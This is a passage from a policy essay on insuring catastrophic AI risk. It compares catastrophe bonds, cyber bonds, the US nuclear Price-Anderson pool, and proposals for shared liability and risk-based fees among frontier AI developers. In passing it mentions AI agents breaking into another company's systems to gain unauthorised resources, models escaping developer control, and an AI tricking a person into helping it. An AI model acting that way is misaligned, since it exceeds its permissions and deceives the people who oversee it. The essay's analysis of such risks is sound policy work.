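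This is decent evidence that sponsors become less careful when investors bear their losses. The effect could be much larger for AI because a careless developer can make an accident more likely, while an insurer can't affect the chance of a hurricane.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a trigger based on measurements of an event can lead to late payment or none. The bank sold the bonds in 2017 with a trigger that combined an outbreak's size, growth and geographic spread. They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died in other countries. They paid for COVID-19 only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

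A trigger for AI could fail in the same way. If a bond paid out only when a model escaped its developer's control, it would pay nothing when criminals used a model that was still under control to shut down a power grid. A bond could also pay out too easily. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which might have met a loose definition of gaining unauthorised resources, although the damage was far from catastrophic. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the lack of an accepted measured event as the reason AI catastrophe bonds don't exist yet. A trigger based on an outage at a developer, or on its decision to withdraw a model, may have little to do with what insurers lose.

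### What cyber bonds suggest

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest precedent for the proposed AI bonds. A 2024 Geneva Association report describes how the insurer Beazley began with private deals in 2023 before selling bonds to a wider group of investors. Most of the early bonds had indemnity triggers. An exception was a bond of just $13.75 million from Hannover Re, whose payout depended on how long parts of a large American cloud service were down.

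The first cyber bonds paid investors more than eight times their expected loss on average, compared with about four times for other risks that are hard to model, such as volcanic eruptions and meteorites. The premium on cyber bonds has since fallen. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports these figures from the rating agency AM Best.

| Bond | Coupon as a multiple of expected loss |
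|---|---:|
| Beazley, 2024 | 10.5 to 11.3 |
| Beazley, latest issue | 5.1 to 8.5 |
| Chubb, 2024 | 6.7 |
| Chubb, latest issue | 5.4 |
| Average property bond, 2025 | 2.97 |

Reti and Weil's coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, in line with the latest cyber bonds, but it looks low for the first bond of a new kind. If investors wanted what Beazley paid in 2024, the coupon would be 21% to 23%, and $50 million a year would support only about $220 million to $240 million of collateral.

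These prices also cast doubt on one of Reti and Weil's arguments. They say that if nobody bought AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that a catastrophe was likelier than developers or regulators had assumed. It might only mean that the bonds were new. Trout and colleagues are sceptical for another reason, which is that developers know far more than investors do. Someone would still have to set standards, audit developers and estimate the risk before the price meant much. (Gabriel Weil is a listed contributor to that report as well, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.)

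The market for cyber catastrophe bonds is still small, with $1.235 billion of widely sold bonds at the end of 2025. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) found that sponsors had issued no new ones by September 2026. The bonds cover only extreme events, and most start to pay once losses from a single incident pass $500 million or more. According to Artemis, the investment manager Man Group argued in July 2026 that these high thresholds should protect investors from the turbulence caused by Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Investors seem willing to cover technological disasters as long as they think a payout is very unlikely.

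### Who caused the accident

Even cyber bonds, which cover a more familiar risk than AI accidents, have caused confusion about which events trigger a payout. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The Geneva Association reports that some investors had not realised that an accident, not just an attack, could trigger their bonds. Insurers also exclude attacks directed by governments, and it is often hard to prove who directed an attack.

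Readers of AI Frontiers raised harder cases in response to Reti and Weil. An AI system might trick a person into helping it, systems from several developers might cause the harm together, or a system might help someone obtain a biological weapon that the person then chose to use. An industry-loss trigger removes the need to choose between developers, but someone still has to decide which losses AI caused. Disputes like these would delay payment to victims and make investors demand a higher coupon.

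### Collateral of $500 million

The proposed collateral is tiny compared with the harm it is meant to cover. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite an estimate of more than $240 billion for a terrorist attack on nuclear power plants. Collateral of $500 million would cover about 0.2% of that, and the entire catastrophe bond market about a quarter. Most catastrophe bonds also pay only once, so if five developers shared the collateral, one accident could leave the other four without cover.

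The surcharge could still prevent accidents too large for the collateral to cover, because developers pay it beforehand. But its size depends on the amount of collateral, and the proposed amount is much too small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $7.6 million an hour, so about 80 minutes of revenue would cover the whole $10 million coupon.

By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's six-week training delay might cost it $1.6 billion in sales. If a bad score on the index added 10 percentage points to the coupon, Anthropic would need about $16 billion of cover, more than a quarter of all catastrophe bonds outstanding, before the surcharge matched that cost. Even if a $5 billion market were divided equally among five developers, each would face a surcharge of only $100 million. Avoiding that surcharge might justify spending on better security or an extra round of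 testing, but it wouldn't determine whether a developer released a leading model.

### Investors who also bet against AI companies

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably lower AI share prices, so bondholders would lose money just when their other investments were doing badly. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

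This protection could be expensive. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of the bonds and bets $30 million against AI shares. If an accident wipes out the bonds and the shares fall by 40%, the investor loses $10 million on the bonds and gains $12 million on the bet. But if there is no accident and the shares rise by 20%, the investor loses $6 million on the bet and earns only $1.2 million from a 12% coupon. In 2009, Pauline Barrieu and Henri Loubergé proposed an alternative, a hybrid catastrophe bond that also protects investors against a stock-market crash. Whoever took on the crash risk would charge for it, so the developer's cover would cost more.

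The hedged investor in this example would also make $2 million from an accident. Ordinary bondholders want the developer to be careful because they lose money if there is an accident, but this investor would have no financial reason to press for safety. Anyone can already bet against AI shares, so the bonds would add little temptation to cause an accident. The larger problem is that some of the people best placed to monitor the developer would stop caring what they found.

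Bondholders could also try to influence the index, because a worse score would raise the coupon on bonds they already held without making an accident more likely. The developer would want a better score than it deserved. The index's producers would therefore have to be as independent as the verifier of a safety trigger on a developer's debt.

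## Pooled liability: nuclear power and proposals for AI

Catastrophe bonds pass the cost of an accident to outside investors. The law could instead make the other developers pay part of it, as it does with the owners of American nuclear reactors. Rivals understand each other's technology better than bond investors do, so they might be better at spotting a dangerous plan, but they would need to be able to see the plan and intervene.

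### Three layers of cover for a reactor

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current amounts.

| Damage to the public | Who pays | Most they pay |
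|---|---|---:|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Above $500 million | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares per reactor | $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total |
| Above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $2.5 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners of every reactor in the pool share the remaining $2 billion, at about $21 million per reactor. Owners pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens. After a very large accident, they could not be charged more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait nearly seven years for all of the money.

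In return for the cap, owners accept all the liability for an accident, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Ordinary insurance policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

No accident has yet cost more than the first layer could pay, so the second layer is untested. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This is good evidence that the scheme can compensate people quickly after a small accident.

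### How much the cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects owners from the cost of the worst accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If one American reactor caused that much damage, the scheme would leave about $74 billion uncovered.

The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. The cap saves the owner an average of about $740,000 a year if the annual chance is one in 100,000, and $7.4 million if it is one in 10,000. For comparison, the average premium for the first layer at a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million.

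Both figures assume that the owner would otherwise have paid in full. But most electricity companies would go bankrupt long before paying $90 billion, so limited liability would provide much of the subsidy even without the Act. The Act at least brings in money from the other owners.

### Inspectors and peer review

The charge on every reactor does little by itself to punish carelessness. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner, so an owner with one reactor pays about 1% of the second layer. Insurance premiums can't do much either, because doubling the premium at a dangerous site with one reactor would cost its owner only another $1.1 million a year.

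Inspections probably matter more. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to plants and share their reports with the owners. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of the liability cover.

The industry also has its own peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout takes this case from a 1996 book by J. V. Rees, who found INPO very effective.

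INPO's power comes partly from another kind of compulsory insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to carry $1.06 billion of cover for cleaning up their own sites. The only seller is a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must belong to INPO. So in practice, an owner that refused peer review could not legally run a reactor.

It is hard to tell how much these arrangements have improved nuclear safety, because the federal regulator also inspects plants and owners already have a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. Trout's account is decent evidence that rivals can discipline each other when insurance is compulsory and a regulator is ready to act, but much weaker evidence that shared liability would be enough on its own.

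### Strict liability up to $200 billion

Trout's 2024 paper proposes applying much of this system to AI. Liability for catastrophes would be strict, exclusive and capped, an approach Trout still favours, and compulsory insurance would back it. The proposal also covers events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, so insurers would have some smaller claims to learn from.

The paper also argues that, under competition, the developers that get ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose three developers with plenty of cash are fully liable for the accident in the running example, and they estimate its chance at 1%, 5% and 9%. The true chance is 5%, so their estimates are right on average. The fast plan gains each developer 10, but they expect it to cost them 4, 20 and 36 in damages, so only the most optimistic one chooses it. A correctly priced premium would stop that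 developer, as it would the overconfident founder in the earlier example.

Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. A $200 billion cap could still have a large effect, because the risky shortcut that added $1 billion to the premium for $20 billion of cover would add $10 billion, about six times the estimated cost of Anthropic's six-week training delay.

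For a company worth $1.4 trillion, though, $200 billion is equivalent to a cap of about 14 in the running example, far below the 200 needed to deter the fast plan. Some dangerous projects may also need to be scaled back to protect outsiders, because no affordable amount of care would make them safe.

### A federal layer above the industry's

No group of private insurers is likely to offer $200 billion of cover to one developer, so several proposals add government backing. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers of cover. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rest (insure the insurers).

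Under the nuclear scheme, reactor owners share the cost of rare, very large accidents, whereas Stetler's pool would make developers share the cost of smaller ones. Developers would then have a reason to help each other fix common faults but less reason to watch for the accidents that could do the most harm.

CSIS prefers that the layers of cover pay in the same order as for nuclear power. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which a developer's own insurance pays the first $500 million, an industry pool pays up to the low tens of billions, and the government is the backstop for both. CSIS warns against copying the federal programme for terrorism insurance, which the same experts consider a subsidy that has encouraged risk-taking.

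The running example shows why a free government layer is a problem. Suppose that after an accident the developer pays its last 20, an industry pool pays 100 and the government pays the remaining 280.

| Who charges the developer according to its plan | Average cost of the fast plan's accidents to shareholders | Shareholders' gain from the fast plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 1 | 9 |
| The pool | 6 | 4 |
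| The pool and the government | 20 | −10 |

Even a pool that prices the risk perfectly leaves the fast plan ahead, because the government covers 70% of the loss for nothing.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the federal layer but wait for better data before adopting it. Waiting is sensible for common accidents, but data on catastrophes may arrive too late to be useful. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes getting estimates by having insurers price hypothetical severe AI accidents, as the federal government already requires them to do for terrorist attacks. These prices would be rough, but they would discourage the fast plan more than having no price.

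Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance and decide who declares one. CSIS points to the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. The case involved about $1.4 billion and lasted until 2024.

### When rivals pay what a failed developer cannot

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers, rather than the government, would have to pay the rest. Friedman borrows the idea from American states, where surviving insurance companies pay the claims of one that fails.

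Suppose only the fifth of five equal developers follows the fast plan. After an accident it pays its last 20, which leaves 380 unpaid. The other four split this and owe 95 each, an expected cost of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75. That gives them a reason to watch the fifth developer. But the fifth still gains 9 from the fast plan, because it loses the same 20 as before. Its choice changes only if the others can act on what they see or charge it for the risk.

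They could charge it through a mutual insurer. If the mutual set the fifth developer's premium at 19, that developer would do better by 10 under the careful plan than under the fast one. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals to protect themselves, as large American law firms have done, and suggests offering better cover to members that meet higher safety standards. But a developer on the fast plan would refuse to join unless the law or the other members could force it to.

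The other four could also pay the fifth to be careful. They lose 19 between them, so a payment of 12 would leave all five better off. No single rival would pay 9 to save 4.75, so at least two would have to cooperate, and each would prefer the others to pay. Such payments would also reward a developer for announcing a reckless plan it did not intend to carry out.

Friedman's best argument is that shared liability gives developers in a reckless race a reason to support rules that someone else enforces. If all five developers chose the fast plan and could pay their shares, each would expect to pay 19 towards the others' accidents and be left with 90, compared with 100 if all were careful. Each would still gain 9 by being the only one to break the rules, but all would be better off if everyone had to follow them. Without shared liability, each gets 109 when all are reckless, so none has this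 reason to support rules.

Friedman also argues that developers would share safety research more freely. If one of the careful developers invented a method that halved the fifth developer's chance of an accident, giving it away would save the inventor about 2.4 a year on average.

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that riskier developers pay a larger share of the pooled liability. The suggested formula resembles the one that sets banks' contributions to federal deposit insurance, and uses measures such as computing power and revenue from AI, which reflect a developer's size better than its carelessness. Even a perfect formula would not deter the only reckless developer in a group, because that developer would pay a share only when one of the others had an accident, and the others are careful.

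The bill could also ruin developers that had done nothing wrong. Half the time, a careful developer in the example is worth only 80, less than the 95 it would owe. The law could let it pay over several years, as reactor owners can. If developers had to pay at once but could avoid paying any amount they couldn't afford, shared liability would make the fast plan slightly more attractive to the other four. Each one's gain from switching to that plan would rise from 9 to about 10.5, because a failed developer has little left to pay for a rival's accident.

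Making rivals pay before the responsible developer had run out of money would weaken that developer's incentives further. Friedman thinks this may sometimes be worthwhile, for instance if the developer were close to an important safety discovery. One of his safeguards is to treat the rivals' payments as a loan. That might work for a company still making large profits, but the developer in the example could not repay 380.

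A court would also have to find the developer liable before rivals owed anything. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that senior officials in the Trump administration favour holding developers liable under existing law. But courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be.

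### Fees set by a survey of experts

A government can't credibly promise to do nothing after a disaster, so developers already have a kind of free guarantee. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging them for it. Every developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to buy cover from the government and pay a fee for each training run.

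The fee works like a tax on risk, so unlike the schemes that rely on payment after the accident, it could discourage a plan even if the resulting disaster were too large for the government to compensate anyone.

The government would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster and survey experts on how likely each one is. To encourage honest answers, Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

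For example, suppose the survey asks whether a certain training run has more than a 2.5% chance of causing a disaster. On average, respondents predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. "Yes" is more common than predicted, so those who said it earn more. People tend to think their own opinion is more widely shared than others think it is, so if most respondents are honest, an expert can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

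Developers would also answer, although they want low fees. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee and make sure that most respondents were independent. A developer might then exaggerate the risk of its rivals' models to raise their fees, which could partly offset any agreement among developers to report low risks. Trout would also fine collusion and reward people who exposed it.

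This method would let developers reveal how worried they were without revealing their technical secrets. But it rewards honesty and effort rather than accuracy, and honest experts can all make the same mistake. Independent experts would also know little about what happens inside each company. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The survey also has to ask experts to assess each developer's precautions as well as the size of its model. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power and gives a sample question about the chance of disaster from a model trained with a given amount. If a careful plan and a fast plan use the same amount of computing power, the developer will pay the same fee for either, so the fee won't affect its choice. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that nuclear plants once paid for government cover, which depended on a plant's maximum power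 output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the fees. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula would encourage research useful to the whole industry, but developers could exploit it by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

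### A few very unequal companies

Most owners of the 95 reactors in the nuclear scheme can pay their share of a $15.8 billion bill without being ruined. If an AI accident left $1 trillion unpaid and five developers split it equally, each would owe $200 billion, more than Anthropic holds in cash.

The surviving developers might also be losing customers when their payments to the pool come due. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. An accident that made businesses distrust these models in general would reduce the value of every member of the pool.

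Unequal wealth among developers makes the pool less reliable but can make monitoring easier. Suppose that three of the fifth developer's rivals could pay only 20 each. The richest rival would then owe 320, an average cost of 16. Unlike any of the equal rivals, it would gain by paying the fifth developer 9 to be careful, even if nobody else contributed. Google might play this role among real developers, but it would also have a motive to push smaller competitors out of the market, and no other developer could cover Google's accidents.

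### What rivals could see and agree to

Reactor owners could share safety lessons with little competitive harm because many of them sold electricity in different regions. An AI developer that opened its training records to a competitor could lose its lead, since the competitor could react to plans it hadn't known about.

Independent inspectors could avoid this problem. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Its staff could tell members how much risk a developer was taking without revealing the developer's methods. All three authors have the same employer, which could gain from the proposal.

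Liability can also make companies more secretive. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the president's AI task force recommended that agencies ease liability so that companies would reveal more. Shared liability would give a developer another reason to stay silent, because its rivals might respond to bad news by raising its premium. The nuclear example suggests giving inspectors a right of access instead of relying on voluntary reports.

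Antitrust law limits what rivals can do with the information. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for competitors to be allowed to coordinate on slowing development. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This was his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration came to share it.

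Ferguson's concern applies to pooled liability too. If developers could set a new competitor's premium or exclude it from compulsory insurance, they could use safety as an excuse to keep it out of the market. Regulators would have to supervise these decisions, and the competitor would need a way to appeal them.

Much of the work might not need an antitrust exemption. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but he would still write an exemption into the law to remove doubt. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sharing inspectors and incident reports seems much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release new models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about agreements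 on release timing.

Leading developers and the White House have signed a voluntary commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation. The commitment could supply some of the standards for a mutual insurer. But INPO could threaten a nuclear operator's insurance and call in a regulator, and the commitment gives developers no such power over each other.

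### Developers outside the pool

A national pool would be hard to extend to developers abroad. In the example, a developer that moved to a country without a pool could choose the fast plan and keep the gain of 9, while the developers that stayed paid for insurance and inspections. If enough developers moved, the pool could make the fast plan more common.

Nuclear treaties offer a partial model for AI liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, which requires at least €700 million of private insurance for an accident, followed by at least €500 million from the country responsible and €300 million from all the member countries together. These amounts are small compared with the cost of the Fukushima accident. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident before they could copy the arrangement.

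*US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that Japanese lenders hesitated to fund American reactors because they feared having to pay for a meltdown. American officials had assured them that they would not be liable, but not in writing. If foreign investors in AI had similar fears, a country could use access to its capital markets to persuade developers to join a liability pool. A written promise that investors would never be liable would remove that pressure on developers.

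Open-weight developers let anyone download their models. An insurer can't inspect every later use of a downloaded model, and the developer can't withdraw it after a warning sign. The developer may also earn too little from models it gives away to pay a premium. The pool would have to charge the premium before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish.

Small developers could also fall outside the pool. The second nuclear layer leaves out reactors below 100 megawatts, which makes sense if a small reactor can do less damage. A compute threshold for AI would be less reliable, because better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. Trout's threshold would adjust for such improvements, but a government agency would have to keep its estimates of them up to date.

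If the law made developers exclusively liable, victims of a foreign or bankrupt developer outside the pool might have nobody to sue. A narrow exception could let them sue businesses that knowingly deployed an uninsured model. Those businesses would have a reason to ask for proof of insurance, much as oil ports do with tankers. This would put some pressure to insure on developers that sell to companies within the law's reach, but it would not affect a criminal who downloads a model and runs it in secret.
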